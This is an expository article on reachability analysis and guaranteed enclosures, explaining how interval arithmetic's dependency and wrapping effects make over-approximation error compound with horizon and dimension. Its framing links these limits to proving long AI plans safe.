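# How over-approximation error grows with horizon and dimension in reachability analysis, and what that implies for proving long AI plans safe

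## Reachable sets, guaranteed enclosures and how their error is measured

Reachability analysis is a family of mathematical methods for finding every state a system could reach, given uncertainty about its starting state and surroundings. It is mainly used to prove that systems are safe. If no reachable state is dangerous, the system is safe under every combination of circumstances the model allows. The idea began with the automatic checking of discrete systems in the early 1980s, and in the 1990s researchers extended it to systems whose states change continuously, such as vehicles and chemical plants (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021, *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*).

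Some proposals for making advanced AI safe require proofs of this kind about plans that run for many steps in environments with very many variables. But a computer can almost never find the reachable states exactly, so it computes a larger set that contains them. The excess grows with the number of steps and variables, which limits how many steps a proof can cover.

Simulation is easier than proof but cannot replace it. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan ran 5,000 random simulations of a small system with three continuous variables and four modes, and only 6 of them entered one particular mode. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random runs missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive search found quite easily.

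### A car and a wall

Take a car braking in front of a wall. Two numbers describe its state, the position p and the speed v, so the dimension n (the number of state variables) is 2. At the start the car is between 0 and 1 metre past a marker and moves at 9.5 to 10.5 metres per second. Depending on the road surface, the brakes slow it by a = 4 to 5 metres per second squared. For a step of 0.1 seconds, while the car is still moving,

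p(k+1) = p(k) + 0.1·v(k) − 0.005·a(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) − 0.1·a(k)

This has the form x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), where x is the state, u is the inputs and disturbances (here the deceleration) and k counts the steps. The reachable set R(k) consists of all states the system can be in at step k, over every allowed starting state, input and disturbance. The horizon K is the number of steps over which safety has to hold. The slowest stop takes 10.5/4, or about 2.6 seconds, so K = 27 covers the whole manoeuvre.

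This case is simple enough to solve exactly, because a car stops after v²/(2a) metres. The car halts between 9.03 and 14.78 metres past the marker, so it stops at least 22 centimetres short of a wall at 15 metres.

Reachable sets can be computed exactly only in rare special cases, and not for linear systems in general (those in which a fixed matrix acts on the state), according to Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022). The problem is harder when a system switches between different dynamics. Chen and Sankaranarayanan cite a proof that no algorithm can decide every reachability question about systems that have three or more variables and move at one constant velocity in each of several regions.

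The usual solution is to compute an enclosure, also called an over-approximation, which is a set E(k) that is guaranteed to contain R(k) but is usually larger. The program starts from a set E(0) that contains every allowed starting state. At each step it computes a set E(k+1) that contains f(x, u) for every x in E(k) and every allowed u. If E(k) contains R(k), then E(k+1) must contain R(k+1), so by induction the guarantee holds at every step up to K.

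Suppose a program encloses the car's stopping positions between 8.9 and 14.9 metres. Every real stopping position lies in that interval and the wall does not, which proves that the car cannot hit the wall, even though the interval is slightly too wide. Now suppose a cruder program returns 8.5 to 15.3 metres. This interval overlaps the wall, though the exact formula shows that the car stops short of it. A different car with worse brakes might reach 15.2 metres and produce the same interval, so an overlap alone proves neither safety nor danger. Specialists call a false alarm like the first car's a spurious counterexample.

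Chen and Sankaranarayanan computed enclosures of the blood glucose levels that a diabetic patient could have over 24 hours under two settings of an automatic insulin pump. For one setting, the enclosure stayed below 260 mg/dl, which proved the bound for the model. For the other, the analysis could not establish the bound, which left open whether the model could exceed it. One remedy is to tighten the enclosure and try again. Another is to compute an inner approximation, a set that contains only reachable states. If this set includes an unsafe state, the model can reach that state. Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues refine both kinds of set for linear systems until the enclosure proves safety or the inner approximation proves a violation.

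Most physical models are differential equations, which give the rate of change of the state at each moment. The standard approach divides the time span into short steps of length τ and computes the set at the end of each step from the set at its start. It also needs sets that cover the times in between, because a car at 10 metres per second travels a metre in 0.1 seconds and could hit a thin post during a step without touching it at the start or end. For linear systems, one construction computes the set at the end of the step, joins it to the starting set with straight lines, and enlarges the result to allow for curved trajectories.

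### The system's own spread and the error added to it

The car's true stopping positions range over 5.76 metres. This spread comes from the uncertain start and brakes, and no algorithm can reduce it. The cruder enclosure is 6.8 metres wide. The extra 1.04 metres are over-approximation error, which a better method could remove.

An enclosure can grow while the true reachable set shrinks. *Computational Complexity of Iterated Maps on the Interval* (Spandl, 2010) studies the logistic map, x(k+1) = μ·x(k)·(1 − x(k)), whose state always stays between 0 and 1. For μ = 2, every starting value strictly between 0 and 1 converges to 0.5, so the true reachable set of a small starting interval shrinks towards a point. But straightforward interval evaluation of the formula multiplies the enclosure's width by μ at each step. An interval of width 0.001 around 0.5 becomes wider than the range from 0 to 1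 in ten steps, and practically all of that width is error.

With μ = 4 the difficulty comes from the system itself. The map is chaotic, so nearby trajectories separate exponentially, on average by a factor of 2 per step. The logarithm of this factor is the Lyapunov exponent. If we know the starting value to within a millionth, the uncertainty grows about a millionfold in 20 steps, and the true reachable set covers nearly the whole range. Even an exact method would return this set. If the range contains an unsafe state, no proof of safety exists, because the system can reach it. Measuring the start more precisely helps little, since each further step requires a starting value known twice as precisely, and 100 steps would take about 30 decimal places.

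Spandl proved that even when the starting state is known exactly, the number of digits a computer must carry grows in proportion to the number of steps, at a rate tied to the Lyapunov exponent. The paper also proves that its algorithm is optimal by this measure. Chaos defeats long-range proofs that depend on where in its range a system will be, but other long-range guarantees remain possible. For example, the state of the logistic map never leaves the range from 0 to 1, so it is easy to prove that it stays below 1.5 over any horizon.

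### How the error grows with the horizon

Let e(k) be the over-approximation error at step k, measured as a distance. Two things happen to it in the next step. The dynamics and the method together magnify or shrink the existing error by a factor of at most λ. The approximations made in the step itself, such as interval evaluation of a formula, a box fitted around a rotated box, or rounding, add at most δ. Hence

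e(k+1) ≤ λ·e(k) + δ

Starting from e(0) = 0, the bound is δ after one step, λδ + δ after two, and δ·(1 + λ + … + λ^(k−1)) after k. Summing the series gives

e(k) ≤ δ·(λ^k − 1)/(λ − 1) if λ ≠ 1, and e(k) ≤ k·δ if λ = 1.

An initial error e(0) adds λ^k·e(0). The recursion has long been in wide use. Spandl derives a version for rounding errors. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024) use it in *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* to bound how far disturbances of limited size can push a system off its undisturbed course. Their λ is a Lipschitz constant of f, which bounds how much one step can stretch the distance between two states. The true spread can therefore grow by the same recursion as the error, with disturbances in place of δ.

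For δ = 0.01 the bound develops as follows.

| λ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.159 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

When λ is below 1, old errors shrink at each step, and the total never exceeds δ/(1 − λ), which is 0.1 here, however long the horizon. At λ = 1, errors add up. Above 1, they compound, but this is hard to see early on because the total after 10 steps is 0.159, not much more than the 0.1 at λ = 1.

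In the compounding regime, reducing the per-step error δ does little to extend the horizon. Making δ ten times smaller at λ = 1.1 adds about 24 steps, whether the horizon was 100 steps before or 1,000. Even when λ is close to 1, the bound becomes large over a long horizon. With λ = 1.01, it is only 1.7 after 100 steps but nearly 21,000 after 1,000. The actual error may be smaller than these upper bounds, but a proof can rely only on the bounds.

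λ depends on the method as well as the system. At μ = 2, the logistic map pulls trajectories together near 0.5, but naive interval evaluation of the map has λ = 2. Much reachability research amounts to reducing the method's λ to that of the system.

For differential equations, shorter time steps reduce the error added at each step but can increase the total. For linear systems, Althoff and colleagues give a scheme whose error shrinks in proportion to the step length τ. However, the description of the set gets longer with every step, and the guarantee no longer holds if the program simplifies the set each time to save memory. Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues explain why in *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis*: some of the error from simplification does not depend on the step length, so halving the step mainly doubles the number of times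 that error is added.

### Measuring the error, and what dimension does to the measures

Three measures of over-approximation error are common. The width ratio is the enclosure's width along an axis divided by the true set's width along the same axis. The Hausdorff distance between an enclosure and the true set inside it is the greatest distance from a point of the enclosure to the nearest point of the true set. The volume ratio is the enclosure's volume divided by the true set's. For the cruder enclosure of the car's stopping positions, the width ratio is 1.18 and the Hausdorff distance is 0.53 metres.

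A width ratio can be misleading when the true set changes size. In a system that settles down, the true set's width may shrink towards zero while the error levels off at a tenth of a millimetre, so the ratio rises without limit even though the enclosure is accurate enough for any practical purpose. In a chaotic system, the ratio can stay close to 1 while the true set and the enclosure both fill the whole range.

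Volume is a more seriously misleading measure in high dimension. Suppose the true set is a box in 100 dimensions and the enclosure is 10% too wide along each axis. The volume ratio is 1.1 to the power 100, or about 13,780. The same power produced the 1,378 in the table, but that figure reflected real growth in a distance, whereas no side of this enclosure is more than 10% too wide. Volume can just as easily understate the error. If 99 axes are exact and the last is ten times too wide, the volume ratio is only 10. This second enclosure looks over a thousand times better by volume, but it is much worse if the wall lies along the overwide axis. Taking the 100th root of the ratio recovers the 1.1 for the first enclosure but gives 1.02 for the second, which hides the tenfold error.

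The Hausdorff distance also depends on dimension, but less strongly. If the sides of the true box are 1 metre long, the 10% enclosure overshoots by 5 centimetres on each side, but its corners lie half a metre from the true corners, because the distance between corners grows with the square root of n. Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues point out that computing the Hausdorff distance exactly is NP-hard even between two zonotopes (one of the standard shapes, described below), so they work with upper bounds. For a safety proof, the excess in the direction of the unsafe states matters most, and none of the three measures isolates it.

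### Shapes for holding sets, and where the subject began

A computer cannot store an arbitrary set, so each method represents sets using a particular family of shapes. The storage figures for ellipsoids, polytopes and zonotopes come from Althoff and colleagues.

| Shape | Description | Numbers to store in n dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Box | one interval for each variable | 2n |
| Parallelepiped | a box after a linear transformation | n(n + 1) |
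| Ellipsoid | a stretched and rotated ball | n(n + 3)/2 |
| Polytope | the region inside m flat faces | m(n + 1) |
| Zonotope | a centre plus a sum of p line segments | n(p + 1) |
| Taylor model | a polynomial plus an interval for what it misses | depends on the polynomial's degree |

In 100 dimensions, a box takes 200 numbers to describe, an ellipsoid 5,150 and a zonotope with 500 segments 50,100. These modest sizes explain why carrying sets forward became the main approach for larger systems. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) contrasts this approach with methods based on simulation or on the Hamilton–Jacobi equation (a partial differential equation whose solution describes the reachable set). The computation those methods need grows exponentially with the number of variables, while for many set-based methods it grows only polynomially. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report analyses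 of linear systems with more than a billion variables, but of nonlinear systems with only tens. Even when the computation is feasible, it can return a set too large to prove anything.

The box is the oldest of these shapes in guaranteed computation, and its use goes back to the American mathematician Ramon Moore. Eldon Hansen and Bill Walster recall in *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)* (2016) that Moore conceived of interval analysis in 1958 at the aerospace company Lockheed, and soon developed the first practical general-purpose interval program, which solved differential equations. Reliable Computing's *Ramon E. Moore* dates his dissertation to 1962, and his book *Interval Analysis* followed in 1966. Moore had forerunners, including several Russian mathematicians from the 1920s onwards, but their work did not start a research tradition. Research in this area continues. *End Cover for Initial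 Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) gives new algorithms for the solutions of a differential equation that start in a given box, and analyses the algorithms' computational complexity.

Hansen and Walster recall that Moore readily admitted that the interval version of Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, gave surprisingly wide bounds. Four decades later, Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, still named overestimation as the potential drawback of verified methods.

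## The dependency problem: interval arithmetic forgets that two terms share a variable

Much of this overestimation arises while a program evaluates a single formula. Interval arithmetic replaces every number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, and it has one rule for each operation:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

[a, b] · [c, d] = [the smallest of ac, ad, bc and bd, the largest of them]

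[a, b] / [c, d] = [a, b] · [1/d, 1/c], provided that [c, d] does not contain 0

Each rule is exact for two unrelated quantities. The program rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so rounding cannot break the guarantee. It encloses the range of a longer formula by applying the rules one operation at a time, and the resulting interval can be much wider than the true range.

Interval arithmetic treats repeated occurrences of a variable as independent, which can make its bounds wider than the true range. This is called the dependency problem. The simplest example is x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The true value is 0, but interval subtraction gives −1 to 1, because it subtracts the highest possible x from the lowest and the lowest from the highest. It uses only the bounds, so it gives the same result for x − y, where y is an unrelated variable between 0 and 1.

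Neher and colleagues give the example x/(1 + x) for x between 1 and 2, where the true range is [1/2, 2/3]. The denominator lies between 2 and 3, so the division rule gives [1/3, 1], which is four times as wide as the true range. To reach the bound 1/3, x would have to be 1 in the numerator and 2 in the denominator. Rewriting the function as 1 − 1/(1 + x) makes x appear only once. The term 1/(1 + x) lies in [1/3, 1/2], and subtracting it from 1 gives exactly [1/2, 2/3].

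The width therefore depends on the expression as well as the function. Xu, Lai and colleagues (2026) call this distinction crucial in *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision*. Moore proved that interval evaluation of a continuous function is exact if each variable occurs at most once in the expression, but few expressions can be rearranged to meet this condition (Alefeld and Mayer, 2000, *Interval analysis*).

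### One variable, four steps

When a program feeds each result back into the formula, the excess compounds. An example is the logistic map with μ = 2, x(k+1) = 2·x(k)·(1 − x(k)), with a starting value between 0.45 and 0.55. If x differs from 0.5 by d, the next value is 0.5 − 2d². Since d is at most 0.05 at the start, the true range after one step is 0.495 to 0.5.

| Step | True width | Computed interval | Computed width |
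|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.405 to 0.605 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 0.320 to 0.720 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.179 to 0.979 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.007 to 1.607 | 1.6 |

To see why the computed width doubles exactly, let the current interval be [a, b], with both bounds between 0 and 1. Then 1 − x lies in [1 − b, 1 − a]. None of these bounds is negative, so the multiplication rule gives [a(1 − b), b(1 − a)], and the next interval is twice that. Its width is

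2b(1 − a) − 2a(1 − b) = 2b − 2ab − 2a + 2ab = 2(b − a)

Both new bounds combine x = a in one place with x = b in the other, which no single x can satisfy.

After step 4 the upper bound is above 1, so this derivation no longer applies and the width grows faster. It is 5.1 after step 5 and about 33 after step 6. A program that knows the state stays between 0 and 1 could cut the interval back to that range, but it would never recover any precision, because the next interval would be 0 to 2, which the program would cut back to 0 to 1 again.

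In one dimension, none of this excess comes from storing the range as an interval, because the exact range of a continuous function over an interval is itself an interval.

The result depends on how the map is written. Interval evaluation of 2x − 2x² quadruples the width of an interval centred on 0.5. The equivalent expression 0.5 − 2(x − 0.5)² contains x only once, so interval evaluation gives the true range at every step, provided the program has a separate rule for squares. If the program multiplies the interval for x − 0.5 by itself, the dependency problem returns and the result is twice too wide, as Alefeld and Mayer's treatment of x − x² illustrates.

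### Dependence, cancellation and wrapping

Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, divides overestimation into three kinds: dependence, cancellation and wrapping. Dependence arises when a variable occurs more than once, and Neumaier regards the other two as special forms of it. Cancellation occurs when large terms nearly cancel in an addition or subtraction, so the result is small but the widths of the terms still add up. Wrapping is excess that builds up through long chains of nested operations.

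The expression 1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 − x) − 2/(1 − x²) equals zero for every x between −1 and 1, but interval evaluation for x between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a lower bound of about −0.2. Methods that carry polynomials, such as Taylor models, can cancel such terms algebraically before they compute bounds.

The repeated doubling in the logistic map is partly wrapping by Neumaier's definition, because it builds up over nested steps. Neher and colleagues use "wrapping" more narrowly, for the error from using a box to enclose a set of another shape, and they distinguish it from the dependency problem. The narrower usage is more practical because it separates an error that a better formula can reduce from one that needs a better-fitting shape.

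### Approximation order and centred forms

The excess shrinks as the input box shrinks, at a rate that depends on the method. A method has approximation order s if, for every box of maximum width ε ≤ 1 inside a fixed region, the computed range is at most C·ε^s wider than the true range. The constant C may depend on the function and the region but not on the box.

Naive evaluation (applying the four rules to the formula as written) has order 1, so halving the box roughly halves the excess. The true range usually halves too, so the relative excess stays the same. Centred forms have order 2, so halving the box cuts the excess to about a quarter. Moore conjectured this second-order property and Hansen first proved it, according to Alefeld and Rokne (*On the evaluation of rational functions in interval arithmetic*, 1981).

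To compute a centred form, choose a point c in the box, usually its midpoint, and write

f(x) = f(c) + s(x)·(x − c)

Here s(x) is the slope, the average rate of change of f between c and x. The program evaluates f at the point c, which adds only rounding error. It then encloses s(x) over the whole box by naive evaluation and multiplies the result by the interval for x − c. The excess in the slope and the size of x − c are both proportional to the width of the box, so their product is proportional to the width squared. A common variant, the mean value form, uses bounds on the derivative instead of the slope.

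For the logistic map with c = 0.5, the slope is 1 − 2x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1 over the starting interval. Multiplying it by x − 0.5, which lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and adding f(0.5) = 0.5 gives the interval from 0.495 to 0.505. This is twice as wide as the true range but a tenth as wide as the starting interval, and it shrinks further at every step.

Another of Neumaier's examples is f(x) = 1/(1 − x) − 1/(2 − x). Near x = 0, the first fraction rises at a rate of 1 and the second at 1/4, so their difference rises at 3/4. Naive evaluation adds the two rates and gets 5/4. The table compares the widths of the resulting ranges.

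| x between | True width | Naive evaluation | Centred form |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 and 0.01 | 0.0150 | 0.0250 | 0.0152 |
| −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.252 | 0.175 |
| −0.9 and 0.9 | 8.91 | 10.04 | 17.69 |

On the two narrower boxes, naive evaluation gives an interval about 1.7 times too wide, and narrowing the box further would not reduce that factor. The excess of the centred form falls about a hundredfold, from 0.023 to 0.0002, when the box is made ten times narrower.

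The centred form does worse than naive evaluation on the widest box. The function's slope is about 0.35 at the left end of the box and 9.5 at the right end. Because the centred form uses one interval for the slope everywhere, it allows for the steepest slope even on the left, where the function is nearly flat. Its lower bound is −8.3, while the true minimum is 0.18. Large higher-order terms can cause the same failure on a box that looks narrow. For 1/(1 + x + 100x²) with x between −0.1 and 0.1, the centred form gives an interval more than three times as wide as the naive one, and it includes negative values although the function is always positive.

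Centred forms also have trouble near stationary points, where the derivative is zero. The width of the true range there is proportional to the square of the box width. The excess shrinks at the same rate, so it never becomes small relative to the range. For example, the centred form of the logistic map around 0.5 is twice as wide as the true range, however narrow the box. The absolute error in this example still goes to zero as the box narrows, which is enough for a safety proof.

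*Improving interval enclosures* (Neumaier, 2015) recommends a refinement called the bicentred form, which uses separate centres for the lower and upper bounds. It gives the exact range, apart from rounding, when the function is monotone in each variable and the bounds on the slopes are good enough, but it typically takes about six times as much computation as an interval evaluation. Methods of order 3 are unlikely to be efficient in general, because computing ranges to that accuracy is NP-hard.

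Over many steps, order 2 produces a threshold. Suppose that the system multiplies the width w of a set by at most L per step and that the centred form adds at most C·w². Then

w(k+1) ≤ L·w(k) + C·w(k)² = (L + C·w(k))·w(k)

If L is below 1, an enclosure that starts narrower than (1 − L)/C keeps shrinking. If L is above 1, the width grows, and once C·w is no longer negligible, the bound grows faster and faster.

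The excess can also grow with the number of variables. Neumaier bounds the excess of a centred form by a sum with one term per variable, proportional to the variable's width times the width of its slope interval. If every slope depends on all n variables, each slope interval can widen in proportion to n. The excess can then grow as n², while the true range of a typical function grows at most as n. Keeping the same relative accuracy may therefore require box widths that shrink as 1/n. This problem is largely absent from systems in which each variable interacts with only a few others.

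### Why rewriting formulas does not scale

A line of algebra removes the whole error for x/(1 + x), but Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Sriboonchitta prove in *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact* that no rewriting of x³ − xy makes interval evaluation exact on every box. When x ranges from 0 to 1 and y is a fixed number between 1 and 3, the minimum lies at x = √(y/3), so the exact lower bound contains a square root of y. The interval rules for arithmetic and whole-number powers cannot produce that root, because they give only fractions of polynomials in the given bounds, even if the fraction differs from case to case. Kosheleva and colleagues add that nobody has a general way to tell which functions have an exact form, or to find it.

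Even when a good rewriting exists, finding it can take an expert. In 2008 Neumaier challenged a mailing list on reliable computing to bound a one-line formula from computer vision, which gives one coordinate of a rotated point in terms of seven uncertain quantities. The naive interval was 244% as wide as the true range. Moore himself supplied a rearrangement that reached 157%, and other approaches reached between 117% and 107%. Neumaier's solution used the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and an identity due to Gauss to reach 102.3%. It needed slightly less computation than naive evaluation, but its argument works only for this formula, and the program gives no useful bound when the inputs fail a simple test. If every step made the interval 2.3% too wide and these errors compounded, the interval would be almost ten times too wide after 100 steps.

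Programs can search for better expressions automatically. Coward, Constantinides and Drane (2022), in *Combining E-Graphs with Abstract Interpretation*, used 39 rewriting rules to generate many equivalent expressions at once, and intersected their intervals. For 1 − 2y/(x + y), with x between 0 and 1 and y between 1 and 2, the original form gives −3 to 1/3. One equivalent form supplies the exact upper bound, 0, and another the exact lower bound, −1. On 40 benchmark formulas the method removed nearly all of the width in several cases, but on average the intervals were still 85% as wide as the naive ones. (Some of the naive intervals may have had little excess to remove.)

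A compiler can also undo a careful rewriting when it simplifies formulas to save time. *Single Use Expressions, Optimizing Compilers, and Rounding* gives the example of 1/(1 + a/b), which a compiler may turn into b/(a + b) to save a division. With a and b both between 10 and 20, interval arithmetic gives the exact range, 1/3 to 2/3, for the original form, but 1/4 to 1 for the simplified one.

Recent computer-assisted proofs therefore tend to compute several enclosures and keep the tightest. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) describes a formula that is algebraically sharper but gives wider bounds on large boxes, because the cancellation that makes it sharper appears only on small ones. The program computes the old and new bounds on each box and uses the smaller. In *A new class of Euler explosions* (2026), the program tries direct evaluation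 and a form based on derivatives, and halves the interval if neither is tight enough.

Long computations make rewriting harder still. The formula for the logistic map after two steps contains the starting value four times, and after 20 steps it contains it more than a million times. Nobody can rearrange a formula that long by hand, so programs work one step at a time or, as in affine arithmetic, record how intermediate results depend on shared variables.

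With several variables, working one step at a time loses information even if the range computed for each variable is exact. Each variable occurs only once in each of the braking car's equations, so interval evaluation gives the exact ranges of the new position and new speed. But both depend on the same old speed and deceleration, so the box formed from these ranges contains pairs the car cannot reach, such as the furthest position with the lowest speed. The next step starts from the whole box, including those pairs.

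## The wrapping effect: excess that compounds each time a set is re-enclosed

Each time a program fits a new box around a slanted set, as it does for the braking car, it adds more unreachable states to those already included. This compounding excess is called the wrapping effect. Neher and colleagues date its discovery to Moore in 1965, and Zhang and Yap (2025) point out in *A Novel Approach to Initial Value Problems* that experts have tried to reduce it ever since.

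### Moore's rotating square

Moore's classic example is the pair of differential equations x′ = y and y′ = −x, which describe small swings of a frictionless pendulum with position x and velocity y in suitable units. Every point (x, y) circles the origin at the same constant rate, so a square of starting states rotates without changing size or shape and returns to its original position after one full turn.

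Suppose a program fits a new box around the set each time it has turned by an angle θ, between 0 and 90 degrees. If the square has sides of length w, the smallest box around the turned square has sides of length

w·(cos θ + sin θ)

When a square of width w is rotated by an angle θ, the smallest box around it with sides parallel to the axes has width w(cos θ + sin θ). At 45 degrees the box is √2, or about 1.41, times as wide as the square and has twice its area. The box is also a square with sides parallel to the axes, so rotating it by the same angle and enclosing it again multiplies the width by the same factor.

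All the excess comes from storing a tilted square as an upright box. The dependency problem adds none, because each variable occurs only once in each formula. Interval evaluation therefore gives the exact ranges of the new x and the new y.

| Steps per full turn | Angle per step | Width factor per step | Width factor per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.414 | 16 |
| 20 | 18° | 1.260 | 102 |
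| 100 | 3.6° | 1.061 | 366 |
| 1,000 | 0.36° | 1.0063 | 515 |
| limit for ever smaller steps | | | 535 |

Quarter turns add no excess, because a square turned by 90 degrees is still an upright box. Below 45 degrees, smaller steps make the result worse. Each step widens the box by a factor of cos θ + sin θ, which is about 1 + θ for a small angle θ in radians. Halving the step therefore halves the excess that each step adds, but it also doubles the number of steps, so the excess compounds more often. As the steps shrink, the total growth in width over a full turn of 2π radians approaches a factor of e^(2π), or about 535.

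Anguelov and Markov (1998), in *Wrapping Effect and Wrapping Function*, proved that the enclosures from a certain type of method converge to a limit, which they called the wrapping function. There is no wrapping effect exactly when this limit equals the smallest box around the true solutions. For the rotating square, the limiting box after time t is e^t times as wide as the original square, while the smallest box is never more than 1.41 times as wide.

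Neher and colleagues illustrate the effect with a starting box, with x between 0 and 0.1 and y between 1 and 1.1, that rotates about the origin. No real state ever gets further than 1.105 from the origin. When the set is re-enclosed every 45 degrees, the computed box is 1.6 wide after one full turn, 25.6 after two and about 10¹¹ after ten.

### The general law for linear steps

The same calculation works for any linear step x(k+1) = A·x(k) + b, where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed list of numbers. The new value of each variable is a weighted sum of the old values. Multiplying an interval by a number a multiplies its width by |a|, and adding intervals adds their widths, so a minus sign in A never makes the result narrower. If w(k) is the list of the box's widths at step k, then

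w(k+1) = |A|·w(k)

where |A| is the matrix A with its minus signs removed. If b is also uncertain, its widths are added at every step.

After k steps the box has widths |A|^k·w(0), while the smallest box around the true set has widths |A^k|·w(0). The second can be smaller because products with opposite signs can cancel when A is multiplied by itself, but |A| has no negative entries, so nothing cancels in |A|^k. For example, two 45-degree turns make a 90-degree turn, whose matrix has two entries of 0, one of 1 and one of −1. All four entries of |A|^2 are 1, so a box that starts square comes out twice as wide as it should.

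The spectral radius ρ(A) is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A. In the long run, multiplying by A changes sizes by roughly this factor per step. The true set scales by ρ(A) and the boxes by ρ(|A|), which is never smaller. The factor ρ(|A|) takes the place of λ in the earlier recursion for error growth. For a rotation by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees, ρ(A) is 1 and ρ(|A|) is cos θ + sin θ.

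ρ(A) can be below 1 even when ρ(|A|) is above 1. Suppose each step turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 20%. Then ρ(A) is 0.8, but ρ(|A|) is 0.8·√2, or about 1.13. After 50 steps, the true set is about 1/70,000 of its original width, while the box is 479 times its original width.

*A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods*, by Nedialkov and Jackson, treats wrapping as a form of numerical instability. Earlier work had mostly looked for shapes that fit the true set closely. Nedialkov and Jackson instead aim for a more stable way of advancing the solution, and they can analyze that stability through eigenvalues, without complicated geometry.

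The law assumes that the program computes A as a single matrix before inserting any intervals. Moore's first method for differential equations instead added the change over a step to the starting interval as a separate term. For x′ = −x and a step of 0.1, it computes x − 0.1·x. The true width falls by about 10%, but interval subtraction adds the two widths, so the result is 10% wider. Neher and colleagues note that enclosures from this method widen at every step, whatever the system does. This excess comes from the dependency problem, and it compounds as wrapping does.

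For a linear system, a program can avoid wrapping the initial set at every step by computing A^k first and applying it once to the starting box. But rounding errors and disturbances enter at every later step, and each needs its own power of A. Nonlinear systems have no single matrix, and a program usually has to split a long trajectory into short pieces to verify it at all, as Neumaier explains. Each piece has its own matrix of derivatives, and the box widths grow with the product of the absolute values of these matrices.

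### A stable filter with exploding bounds

*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) gives the example of a digital filter, a rule that turns one stream of numbers into another by combining recent values. The filter has ρ(A) ≈ 0.949, so in the long run any disturbance shrinks by about 5% per step, and the state settles near 14. But ρ(|A|) ≈ 2.208, and when Revol ran the filter in interval arithmetic, the interval was about 4·10¹⁷⁰ wide after 500 steps.

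At this rate, after about 400 more steps the bounds would exceed the largest number that double-precision arithmetic can represent. The interval would still be a valid enclosure, since it contains the true state, which is near 14, but it would rule out nothing. Simulating the same filter is reliable because the filter damps rounding errors.

### Dimension and horizon together

In two dimensions, a rotation can widen a square box by a factor of at most √2 per step. Revol notes that for an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection, which preserves all distances) in n dimensions, the absolute values of the entries in a row can add up to as much as √n. A box with equal sides can therefore become up to √n times as wide in one step.

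Hadamard matrices reach this limit. Their entries all have the same size and differ only in sign, and their rows are perpendicular to one another. For four variables, one such matrix gives the step

x₁(k+1) = ½·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

x₂(k+1) = ½·(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)

x₃(k+1) = ½·(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

x₄(k+1) = ½·(x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄)

where the values on the right are those at step k. Applying this step twice returns every state exactly to where it was, so the true set is the same after every even number of steps. But each new variable is half the sum or difference of four intervals of width w, so its interval is 2w wide, and the box doubles at every step.

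With n variables, the entries are 1/√n or −1/√n, and the box's width grows by a factor of √n per step, or n^(k/2) over k steps. At the even steps in the table, all of this growth is error.

| Variables n | Factor per step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 32 | 3·10⁷ |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 | 10¹⁵ |
| 64 | 8 | 64 | 10⁹ | 10⁴⁵ |
| 1,024 | 32 | 1,024 | 10¹⁵ | 2·10⁷⁵ |

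A typical rotation in many dimensions is nearly as bad as the Hadamard matrix, which is an extreme case. The entries of a randomly chosen orthogonal matrix have an average size of about 0.8/√n, so boxes grow by a factor of about 0.8·√n per step. With 1,024 variables, that factor is about 26, compared with 32 for the Hadamard matrix.

Most physical systems have far more structure than a random matrix. The state of a thousand separate, identical pendulums has 2,000 variables, but each depends on only two of them, so ρ(|A|) is the same as for one pendulum. In any system, ρ(|A|) is at most the largest sum of absolute values in a row of A. Adding variables does not raise this bound if each variable interacts with only a few others and the interactions are limited in strength. The growth in width therefore depends on how densely the variables interact, not only on how many there are.

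The volume of the box grows much faster than its width. Neumaier derives a lower bound for systems that preserve volume, which include many mechanical systems without friction. Let q = ρ(|A|), and suppose that rounding or approximation puts an error of at least δ into every variable at the first step. The error in variable i after k steps is then at least

q^(k−1)·δ·u_i

where the numbers u_i are not negative, the largest of them is 1, and together they form an eigenvector of |A| for the eigenvalue q. Multiplying the widths of all n sides gives a volume of at least

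C·q^(nk)

where C depends on δ, q and the u_i. Because the true volume never changes, the volume ratio grows exponentially with the product of dimension and horizon. Neumaier shows that, apart from degenerate cases, q is at least 1 for such systems, and usually it is significantly larger.

For 50 separate pendulums, with 100 variables in total, eight steps of 45 degrees make each side of the box 16 times too wide. The volume becomes 16¹⁰⁰ times too large, which is more than 10¹²⁰. A safety check on one pendulum's position would be affected only by the factor of 16.

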